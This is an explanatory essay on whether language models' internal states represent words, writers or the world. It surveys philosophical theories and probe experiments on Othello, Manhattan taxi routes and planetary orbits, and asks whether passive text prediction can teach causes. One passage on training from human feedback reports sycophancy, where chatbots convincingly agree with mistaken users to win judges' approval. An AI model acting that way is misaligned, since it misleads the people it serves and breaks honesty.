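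Their other reply uses a barometer, an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A drop in air pressure causes both the barometer's reading and the storm that follows. On Stampe's view, the reading represents the storm, although neither causes the other. Text is often connected to events in this way. Suppose a newspaper reports that someone left a gate open, and then that a dog bit the postman. After the first sentence, a model may enter a state that makes it expect a bite. The bite didn't cause that sentence, but the open gate led to both. A brain that predicts the future needs connections like this too, because future events can't have caused its present state.

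These replies show that a state in a text predictor could be about cats, but not that it is. The causal chain from cats to the model also contains the writers' beliefs and the words they chose. The same problem arises with the barometer, whose reading carries information about air pressure as well as storms. A sailor uses it to anticipate storms, and a mountaineer can use it to estimate altitude, though the causes of its readings are the same.

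Jerry Fodor, another philosopher who based content on causes, proposed a way to choose which cause a state is about. Painted mules can trigger a person's zebra state, but only because zebras do, so the state is about zebras. This test seems to favour words when applied to a text predictor. If the model stopped responding to the word "cat", cats could hardly affect its cat state, but the word would still trigger that state if cats died out and people went on writing novels about them. However, a person's zebra state also depends on responding to light from zebras, and nobody concludes that it is about light. Fodor's test therefore needs an independent reason to disregard the intermediate steps.

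### What a match is used for

On the structural account of content, a match counts only if the system uses it. In the earlier example, a model could learn a map of towns from written travel times, with A at 0, B at 2 and C at 5. Suppose a new bypass cuts the drive from B to C to two hours, but everyone keeps writing that it takes three. The model's layout still matches the written times, but the drive from A to C now takes four hours instead of five.

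An old paper map that omits the bypass is still a map of the roads, because drivers use it to get around and it can mislead them about when they will arrive. The model's layout serves to predict sentences, and here it does that perfectly, so on this theory it seems to be about what people report. That conclusion might change if some drivers also wrote that they had left B at noon and reached C at two. To predict both kinds of sentence, the model would have to keep track of both the actual and the reported driving times.

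*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) sets a requirement for language models like the one for the rats' maps of their mazes. The correspondence between a model's states and the world has to help explain how the model succeeds at its task, which is difficult to show when the task involves only text. The paper still treats it as a real possibility that models trained on text represent things outside the text.

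In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. These conditions explain why use matters. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it, but to a traveller it represents the streets and not the ink, because the traveller's behaviour has nothing to do with the ink.

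Yetman argues that language models meet these conditions in some cases, but takes no position on whether their states represent features of text or of the wider world. A text predictor's only behaviour is to assign probabilities to tokens. When it gives "bark" a high probability, we could describe this as behaviour related to dogs or to the word "bark", and the four conditions don't determine which description to use.

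Another question is what people use the whole model to represent, as they might use a climate model to represent the climate. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of appropriate pieces of language, defined by its makers, and doesn't directly represent the world. People mostly use it to generate fictitious members of that class. But this describes what the model represents as a tool, and its internal states might still be about things in the world, such as dogs.

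### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, independently of the people who interpret them. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Language models compute with *vectors*, which are lists of numbers, but a version of the problem remains. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023; final version 2026) named it and proposed a solution.

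"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes *referential grounding*, the link between a representation and a thing in the world, from links between representations. Connecting the word "dog" to "pet" and "furry" only links representations. So does connecting it to an image of a dog, because we would still have to explain what makes the image about dogs. The paper therefore argues that adding pictures to a language model doesn't by itself give the model referential grounding.

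Their own solution comes from *teleosemantics*, the family of theories that tie content to a history of selection, as the usual answer to the frog and the bee does. They set two conditions:

- The state must stand in the right causal and informational relation to something in the world.
- A history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can satisfy the first condition because people who live in the world write it. Most people have never come into contact with enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. A language model is connected to uranium in the same way, through what people have written. Unlike a person, though, it depends on such reports for everything.

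The second condition is harder to meet. During training, the immediate function of a model's states is to predict the next token, which is a fact about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this from an ultimate function that the states might serve by predicting tokens, such as tracking how things are in the world. They describe two ways a model could acquire such a function.

#### Feedback from people

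Their more confident argument concerns models that developers train further on human judgements. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, and the training program then adjusts the model to make such answers more likely. A state survives this process because it helps the model give true answers. Whether it does so seems to depend on the world and not only on which words usually follow which. The state can then be wrong about the world, which must be possible if it is to have content, and the model doesn't need to be accurate every time.

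In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's states are about anything, when most of what makes language models impressive comes from the earlier stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and content are separate matters. A simple animal can have states about its surroundings, and a complicated machine might have none. Their reply seems right, since a small change in what counts as success could change a state's function without changing much else.

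A more serious objection is that the judges reward what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues from teleosemantics that states formed by text prediction represent statistics about which words occur together, and that training on human feedback redirects them towards human beliefs. This matters when the judges are wrong, because a model that gives a judge a convincing falsehood gets the same reward as it would for the truth. A frog that swallows a convincing plastic pellet, by contrast, gets no nourishment.

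Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite research showing that non-expert judges often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a mistaken user. The resulting tendency of chatbots to agree with people is known as sycophancy. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that judges are right often enough for truth to explain most of the rewards. But their argument would be stronger for training in which success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running a model's code to see whether it works.

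#### Prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière's other argument, which they make more tentatively, covers text predictors without such feedback. There are many more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so working out which situation a text describes saves memory, as the layout of the towns did.

Suppose there are 20 situations, 500 ways to describe each one, and 30 questions that might come next. A model that learned the answer separately for every combination of description and question would need 20 × 500 × 30 = 300,000 associations. A model that first identified the situation would need 20 × 500 = 10,000 associations to link descriptions to situations, and 20 × 30 = 600 to link each situation and question to an answer. Training should favour the second model, which has a state for each situation.

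The calculation shows why a model would have such states, but not whether they are about the situations or about what the descriptions have in common. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that tracking the world may be an efficient way to predict words. States that track the world for this purpose can still be about the world. A frog detects flies to survive and reproduce, but its fly-detecting state isn't about survival or reproduction.

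A text predictor can succeed even when the text it predicts is false. If a novel describes a dog hearing the postman, a state that leads the model to expect barking succeeds as long as the novelist wrote about barking, whether or not the dog exists. On a theory like Millikan's, which looks at the conditions under which a state has led to success, this favours the view that the states are about writers. Success also depends on the facts only where the text can't easily depart from them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is a small model that learned to predict legal moves from records of the board game Othello, where a move is legal only if the pieces are in the right places. They expect prediction alone to produce states about the world in limited domains like this, but not across everything a model has read.

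#### Two identical models

Because function depends on history, two identical models could have states about different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine one model trained on both text prediction and human feedback, and another trained only on text prediction that ends up with the same weights by an extraordinary coincidence. The two would produce the same answers, but the states that get their content from feedback in the first model wouldn't have that content in the second.

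If they are right, researchers can't determine what a model's states are about by examining the model alone, and also have to know how it was trained. Kiefer and Hohwy's internalism implies instead that identical models must have identical contents, however they were trained.

In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states might not correspond to human concepts at all, since its training is so unlike a human life. A state might track a feature that is useful for prediction but that no person has ever identified. The feature could still belong to words, writers or the world, but it would be harder to tell which.

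### Applying the constancy test to text

Schulte's appeal to constancy suggests testing whether a text predictor enters the same state for different sequences of tokens such as "The dog barked", "The hound gave a bark", the misspelled "The dog barkt" and the German "Der Hund bellte".

A state that stays the same only across different spellings of a word might still be about that word. A state shared by paraphrases and translations can't be about any particular word, because the sentences have none in common. But the sentences share a meaning, and their writers had much the same thought. In vision, the many images of a dog have nothing in common nearer to the eye than the dog itself, whereas sentences about a dog also share what their writers meant. Constancy across wordings therefore shows that a state's content goes beyond the words, but the state may still be about what the writers meant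 rather than about the world.

To test whether a model's states are about the world, we need sentences that differ in meaning and share only a cause in the world. Suppose we train a model only on writers who think the morning star and the evening star are different bodies, though both are Venus. When the morning star stops appearing before sunrise, the evening star appears after sunset some days or weeks later. A model that tracked a single body could use reports of one to predict reports of the other. If it did, we couldn't explain the shared state by the writers' beliefs, because none of them thought there was only one body.

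A sceptic's objection that this state is about a pattern in the reports gives no reason to treat the model differently from a person, because the same reasoning would make a person's idea of Venus about a pattern of light. The test is harder to run on ordinary training text, because writers have usually noticed the connection already and a model can learn it from them.

### Reference inherited from other speakers

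Another approach begins with the words a model produces instead of its internal states. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that names keep their reference as they pass from speaker to speaker. Many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered the axioms of arithmetic named after him, but Richard Dedekind discovered them earlier. These people are still talking about Peano, even though their belief about him is false.

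*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) summarizes Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's 2024 argument that the text that goes into a language model is more than bare strings, because its words have histories of use that connect them to things. A model's word "Peano" could therefore refer to Peano even if the model had never met him and had no accurate information about him, just as a person's word can.

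Gary Ostertag replied in 2025 and remains sceptical. Stone and Stojnić trace such scepticism to the view that meaningful language requires an intention to communicate, which chatbots probably lack. Kripke's own account also gives intentions a role. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has broken the chain, because they didn't intend to use the name as others had. Defenders of inherited reference could answer that training replaces this intention, since it pushes a model to continue the existing use of a name. Training may be a good substitute if intentions mattered only because they kept usage stable, but not if they mattered because they made the words the speaker's own.

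Stone and Stojnić think the sceptics ask too much. On their view, a chatbot's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning, and is true, because of the social conventions of English. The chatbot needs no mind or intentions for this. They add that we could not call some of a chatbot's sentences false if those sentences had no meaning.

Even if a language model's sentences are meaningful, that wouldn't show what its internal states are about. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the case to someone who knows no French and reads French sentences aloud phonetically. The sentences might be meaningful, but we learn nothing from that about what the reader has in mind.

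Rhee tries to connect the two questions. Rhee accepts that reference can pass through text, but thinks the usual picture, in which a word is linked to a thing, leaves out how reference works in practice. We judge whether people are talking about Paris by how they use the word. They can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections, explain how the city relates to other things and keep track of it through a conversation. Rhee calls such a pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses a *referential profile*. When a model is trained on text, the part of this pattern that people have expressed in words becomes relations between numbers inside the model. The model's reference would be derivative, because it depends on people who have dealt with Paris in ways other than through text.

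A profile explains better than a bare chain of speakers how inherited reference could affect what a model does, but it doesn't replace the chain. If someone's whole profile for "Peano" were "the person who discovered the axioms", the profile alone would make their use of the name refer to Dedekind. Partly for this reason, Rhee keeps the historical connection, so the account still relies on the writers to link the model's words to the world.

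The table sets out the verdict of each approach and what would change it.

| Approach | What the states are about | What the verdict depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes (Goldstein and Levinstein) | Undetermined, though the world is a candidate | A reason to prefer cats to the writers and words that come between |
| Structural resemblance | Undetermined; writers where their reports depart from the facts | What the model uses the match for |
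| Yetman's four conditions | Undetermined | Whether predicting "bark" counts as behaviour related to dogs |
| Function, from text prediction alone | World in limited domains (Coelho Mollo and Millière); words (*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*) | Whether the text could depart from the facts without making prediction worse |
| Function, after human feedback | World (Coelho Mollo and Millière); people's beliefs (*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*) | Whether rewards follow the truth or the judges' opinions |
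| Constancy | Writers or world | Whether the sentences share a cause without sharing a meaning |
| Inherited reference (Mandelkern and Linzen) | World, but for the model's words and not its states | Whether passing on a name requires an intention |
| Referential profiles (Rhee) | World, by way of the writers | Whether a pattern of use taken from text is enough for reference |
| The model as a tool (Ruyant) | Words | Whether the question concerns the whole model or its internal states |

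## What experiments find inside text predictors

Several of these verdicts depend on what information a model tracks and how it uses that information, which researchers can investigate by looking inside the model. Their clearest results come from networks trained on sequences of game moves, street directions or planetary positions. These networks learn by predicting the next token, as text predictors do, but the researchers know exactly what process produced the tokens and can check whether the network has recovered that process.

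### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a variable off a model's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model keeps track of whether the dog in a story is asleep. They run the model on many stories, record its activations and label each story "asleep" or "awake". They then train the probe on most of the stories and test it on the rest. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

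score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

A score above some threshold means "asleep". If the probe is right about new stories, the activations carry information about whether the dog is asleep.

A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. A flexible probe can also compute much of the answer itself, so researchers often train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights for comparison. A probe's failure is hard to interpret too, because the model may hold the information in a form that the probe can't read.

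An *intervention* tests whether the model uses what the probe detects. Researchers keep the story the same but change the activations until the probe reads "awake". If the model then predicts that the dog will bark at the postman, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, the model relies on that part of its state.

In terms of Yetman's four conditions, a probe can show that a state carries information about a feature, and an intervention can show that the model exploits that information. But the model would respond the same way whether the state was about sleeping dogs or about what writers say of them, so these tools alone can't show which it is about.

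### A game board learned from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the state of the whole board, which changes with every move.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in records of games. Each token stood for the square where a player had put a disc, and the network was given no information about the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't memorized games, the researchers trained another network on data that left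 out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games with all four openings was still only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. A slightly more complex probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent when trained on an untrained network.

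The researchers changed the network's activations so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, which changes the legal moves. They counted as errors any illegal moves the network predicted and any legal moves it missed. Judged against the altered board, the network made an average of 2.68 errors per case before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edit worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce. The network can't have memorized the right moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it was using a model of the board.

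The linear probes failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the same rule works for both players. A linear probe for these categories classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. A probe for black and white also has to combine the owner with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. With the player and opponent categories, adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations was enough to change a disc's recorded owner, and the network's predictions changed accordingly.

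They also found that the network used shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty and most of these are legal moves. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to have used both the board and the shortcuts. A later retest, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), also supports the view that such networks learn the structure of the game and don't merely memorize patterns.

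The games came from a program making random moves, so there were no writers whose beliefs the network could have learned instead of the state of the board. However, a list of moves determines an Othello board, so a sceptic can call the board a summary of the list. It is harder to call a dog a summary of sentences about it, because those sentences leave most facts about the dog open.

### Places and dates in language models

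Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama 2, a family of models trained on ordinary text, represents where places are and when things happened. They gave the models the names of almost 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. On places they had not been trained on, probes of the largest model reached an R² of 0.91. For places in New York City, many of them obscure, they reached only 0.36. Probes for time reached 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books.

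A probe like this can appear to find a map that the model doesn't have, because the probe's own weights can supply the geography. Suppose a model only records which country a place is in. A probe could give the "France" feature a weight of 46 and the "Japan" feature a weight of 36, and its predicted latitudes would be about right for Paris (48.9) and Tokyo (35.7).

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Chance would give 50 per cent. Leaving a country out raised the error from 7 to 16 per cent. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right coordinates. They consider this weak evidence that the model has a layout of its own and that the probe learns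 to convert it into latitude and longitude.

They also tested whether a model used the information. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they fixed the activation of a single unit that tracked time, then gave the model prompts saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the unit's value could change the decade the model predicted. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds information about time and place in the lists of numbers that newer models output for a piece of text, but it does not test whether the models use that information.

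These results show that models trained on text learn where things are and when they happened. A model of a situation also has to change as events unfold. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their maps as ingredients of a fuller model, which they only conjecture exists.

### Legal turns and impossible streets

Good predictions don't show whether a network has something like a map or only a set of learned rules. A driver who has only learned rules such as "at this corner, go east" can follow familiar routes perfectly, and might look no different from a driver with a map until a detour requires finding another route.

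In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". They trained some networks on the shortest routes, some on nearly shortest routes and some on random walks. All three kinds almost always predicted a legal next turn, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from their activations more than 90 per cent of the time.

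The researchers argue that a network can almost always predict a legal next move while having learned very little about the game. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, in which players keep dropping discs until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions without tracking the board.

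The researchers compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A network with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the network trained on random walks scored 0.50 and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. The street map the researchers drew from the random-walk network's routes contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

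Detours had similar effects. Without them, the shortest-route network completed 99 per cent of its routes legally. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, that share fell to 66 per cent, and when they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk network still completed about half its routes when they replaced three quarters of the turns.

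Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside these networks and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk network. They edited the taxi's position in the activations, moving it to another intersection next to the destination, and checked whether the next turn was right for the new position. The turn was right in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted random intersections. The network also tracked the direction of the destination. Disabling this tracking left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant places.

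The table compares this network with one of the same size trained on nearly shortest routes.

| Test by Beckmann and colleagues | Nearly shortest routes | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intersections identified from the activations at least 90% of the time | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection correctly predicted from the activations | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections where editing the position worked in most trials | 16.9% | 94.0% |
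| Generated routes without an illegal turn | 74.7% | 91.5% |

The random-walk network had a faithful map but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position on it. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. When the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network predicts a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happened mostly on long trips far from the destination, which were rare in training. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes without illegal turns from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The researchers had to supply the taxi's true position, so the network could not have made this correction itself, but the improvement shows that the map was usable.

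The network's activations also explain the poor score on pairs of routes. In all 146 pairs examined, the activations gave the correct intersection after both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later, when the continuation led to the long trips that the network handled badly.

So the incoherent map drawn from the random-walk network's routes misrepresented what the network had learned. The original conclusion is better supported for the network trained on nearly shortest routes, which had a working compass but hardly any map. Both networks were trained to predict the next token, so that objective alone can't explain the difference. The random walks covered the city in more varied ways, but they also contained nearly three times as many tokens.

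### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999.

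They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. But when they gave it the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits, its predictions for the other points were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, three of which didn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time.

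The same paper tested networks trained on Othello. After further training to reproduce the board, a network often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This is compatible with the earlier probe results, because a probe shows that a classifier with enough labelled examples can find the board, whereas these tests show what a network relies on when it learns something new. In the Manhattan experiment, Beckmann and colleagues found that the network first grouped intersections by their legal turns and only later learned to tell them apart, so such grouping may be a stage on the way to a full map.

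Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. Before training, tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more related than any other two. The network learned their order only roughly (R² of 0.86), and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate a force that depends on distance.

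Using fewer intervals helped, as did giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding noise during training to stabilize its predictions. The remaining difference depended on how much of the orbit the network could use. With a long stretch, it learned to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, while with only the most recent positions, it developed internal states that represented the force. The ellipse describes the orbit accurately, but learning it would not help with a question about forces.

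### Which failures more training could fix

Vafa and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in a world with a limited number of states and fixed rules, such as Othello or a street grid, a network has recovered the rules if it always gives some probability to every legal next token and none to any illegal one. A network that lacks the rules must therefore make mistakes somewhere. More training could in principle correct them, but it may do little because the mistakes may be in sequences that almost never come up. For example, an Othello network trained on about 110,000 championship games scored poorly on the 2024 tests and failed as soon as the researchers introduced unexpected moves, while one trained on millions of random games did well. The researchers didn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

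Changing the training objective can also help. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained models to predict up to four tokens ahead on small street networks. After this training, different routes that reached the same place and had the same destination led to more similar internal states. But the training could also teach false connections. For example, if the only routes in the data are A to C to E and B to D to E, a simple model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthens the link from A to D, which is not in the data, because C and D both lead to E. Adding a penalty for internal states that strayed from the actual sequence of states made the models' routes more reliable.

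Ordinary text is much less regular than these small worlds. People usually write for a purpose, which makes their sentences more like championship games than random ones, but they also describe the same things from many angles and correct one another. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper includes a test closer to everyday language, in which GPT-4 solved puzzles about how three people are seated. It solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues depending on which set it had been given. This is weak evidence about text prediction, because GPT-4 was a finished chatbot, and in the Manhattan experiments a network could fail such a test even when it had the right internal state. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others in which language models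 learning from their prompt formed a suitable internal representation but sometimes failed to use it.

Some failures would survive any amount of training, because the signal doesn't contain the answer. Newton's law gives the force on a planet of mass m₂ at distance r from a star of mass m₁:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

acceleration = force / m₂ = G × m₁ / r²

The planet's mass cancels out, so doubling it doubles the force but leaves the orbit almost unchanged. Even a network that predicts positions perfectly has practically no way to learn the mass. To allow for this in the test across many solar systems, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each orbit in the further training, so the missing mass doesn't explain the network's strange formulas. Without those values, even a perfect predictor could not have calculated the force. Similarly, a text predictor has practically no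 way to learn about anything that makes no difference to what people write.

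## The lack of action and intervention in text prediction

A text predictor can't seek evidence that its training text lacks, but an animal often can. A listener who isn't sure whether a dog is behind the wall can knock on the gate and hear what happens. Supporters of predictive processing think much of what brains know depends on this ability to act, and that a system trained only on text is missing something important.

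### What action adds to prediction

In active inference, an action is a way to reduce prediction error. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) describes two reasons for acting. Sometimes people act to make the world fit a prediction. For example, the body "expects" a temperature of about 37°C, so a cold person asks for a blanket. At other times people take *epistemic action* to gain information, as the listener does by knocking on the gate.

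Di Paolo and colleagues argue that people respond to how quickly they reduce their prediction errors as well as to the errors themselves, and that reducing them faster than expected feels good. This would explain why people don't just seek out places where nothing surprising happens, as we might expect if brains only tried to avoid errors. It would also explain why Sudoku fans choose puzzles that are neither easy nor impossible. A learner that worked this way would test its model where the model is uncertain but can still improve.

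Clark argues that action also helps a brain separate causes from correlations. He often sees his cat together with the furniture in his apartment, but neither causes the other to appear. Treading on the cat's tail, however, does cause wailing, and possibly a scratch. An animal needs to know the difference to choose actions that will have the effects it wants. Text provides only what Clark calls a "verbal fossil trail" of such actions, in sentences like "Andy trod on his cat's tail" and descriptions of what usually happens next. He accepts that words give text predictors a window onto the world, but he thinks these systems can't test what they learn from text. He compares them to someone with a huge library of past experiments who can't carry out any of their own.

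*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Clark and Friston, gives the fullest version of this argument. It compares language models with living organisms, which both have generative models. An organism uses its model to stay alive, so the model has to predict what the organism will sense if it moves in one way or another. Each movement then tests the model. What the organism learns in this way connects its model to its body and surroundings, and gives it a "sense of mattering" on which its later knowledge builds. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that because a language model learns from data it had no part in producing, it lacks a foundation essential for genuine understanding.

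According to the argument, an organism's actions give it evidence about causes, and its need to survive makes some outcomes better for it than others. A system could in principle have such evidence without such a need, or the reverse, so the two points require separate assessment.

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers often build robot control systems on top of a language model and add images and movement later, while people learn in the opposite order. A child has usually handled things that break before learning the word "fragile".

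The same paper also describes a part of the brain's model that seems to come before the animal's own actions. *Grid cells*, which help animals navigate, fire at regularly spaced locations and so provide something like a coordinate system. Their activity can appear before an animal has ever navigated, and movement then aligns it with the surroundings. So evolution accounts for part of the brain's map. The paper concedes that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential, and that active and passive learning might produce similar representations of some domains, such as space.

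### Kittens on a carousel

In the best-known experiment on this question, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in a lit carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and a mechanism moved the other along with it, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested them on a *visual cliff*, which has a shallow side and an apparent drop. Unlike the kittens that had walked, the passive kittens showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

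Held's explanation was that a kitten has to learn how its own movements change what it sees. In a 1970 follow-up study, each kitten had active experience with one eye and passive experience with the other. The kittens passed the tests with the active eye and failed them with the passive one, so it is unlikely that passive transport had simply made them reluctant to move.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* recounts, however, that other researchers have had trouble replicating the original result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues suggested that the passive kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. The kittens that paid more attention learned to distinguish the two sides of the cliff, even though they hadn't walked. They could move their heads, so they were not wholly passive, but walking was apparently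 not necessary.

Both experiments tested whether a kitten could use its sight to guide its movements. They are weaker evidence about whether a passive kitten could represent a drop. A study of babies that Di Paolo and colleagues describe comes closer to this question. Three-month-olds are not yet good at grasping objects and do not understand other people's goal-directed actions. After playing with toys while wearing Velcro mittens, they learned to recognize the same action when an experimenter performed it. So action can help a learner understand events, but the study doesn't show that the babies could only have learned this by acting.

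### Seeing umbrellas and handing them out

There is also a mathematical reason to think that action matters, which doesn't depend on how animals learn. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, the rain always wets the streets, and people carry umbrellas on exactly those days. On a day when we see umbrellas, the probability of wet streets is:

P(wet | umbrellas) = P(wet and umbrellas) / P(umbrellas) = 0.3 / 0.3 = 1

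Now suppose we hand out umbrellas to everyone, whatever the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention like this with the word "do". It replaces the usual reason people carry umbrellas and leaves everything else as it was, so it still rains on 30 per cent of days:

P(wet | do(umbrellas)) = (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3

To calculate this, we had to know that rain causes people to carry umbrellas. In another possible world, people carry umbrellas on 30 per cent of days for their own reasons, and the umbrellas cause the rain. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from a record of the weather, the umbrellas and the streets.

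| | Rain brings out umbrellas | Umbrellas bring on rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days with rain, umbrellas and wet streets | 30% | 30% |
| Days with none of them | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of wet streets if we hand out umbrellas | 30% | 100% |

We could find out whether umbrellas cause rain by handing them out on a single dry day. Handing them out only when it was already raining would teach us nothing, because umbrellas and rain would still appear together as usual. An action therefore has to break the usual pattern to be informative.

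Pearl arranges questions about causes in a hierarchy. The lowest level concerns association, or what we can expect given what we see. The next concerns the effects of interventions, and the highest concerns what would have happened if things had gone differently. The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, for almost every causal model, even complete knowledge of the probabilities at one level leaves some questions at the next unanswered. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) credits the theorem to Bareinboim and colleagues (2022). Extra assumptions can fill the gap. For example, someone who knows that umbrellas can't affect the weather can conclude, without running an experiment, that handing out umbrellas won't make it rain.

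Pearl concluded that machine learning systems that only fit data can't reason about actions or experiments. If that is right, a text predictor could learn that umbrellas and wet streets tend to appear together, but not what would happen if we handed out umbrellas.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Whether this conclusion applies to a text predictor depends on what its text contains. If the text only recorded the weather, the umbrellas and the streets each day, the conclusion would apply. But a newspaper might report that a shop gave everyone a free umbrella and the day stayed dry. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan et al., 2023) points out that the results of an experiment are still data about an intervention when someone reads about them instead of doing the experiment. A model trained on such reports therefore has data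 about interventions, although it didn't carry them out itself and depends on the writers to report them accurately.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) argue in *LLMs don't know anything* that no amount of prediction can provide the notion of making or doing something, which people develop through experience of their own and others' goal-directed actions. They imagine someone watching coloured lights on a wall change from green to yellow to red, over and over. This person can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it.

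The causal hierarchy theorem supports Goddu and colleagues about the lights, because the person on the wall's side of the window only observes. But text can contain the sentence "When the traffic light broke, the colours on the wall disappeared." And if people learn about causes partly from other people's actions, text describes some of the kind of experience they learn from. Goddu and colleagues could answer that we understand other people's actions only because we have acted ourselves. The study of babies in mittens fits this answer but doesn't show that it holds for every kind of learner.

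They also argue that a language model is a tool and doesn't know anything, just as a map doesn't know the way home. That argument doesn't depend on how the model learned about causes, so if it is sound, it would apply equally to a model that had done its own experiments.

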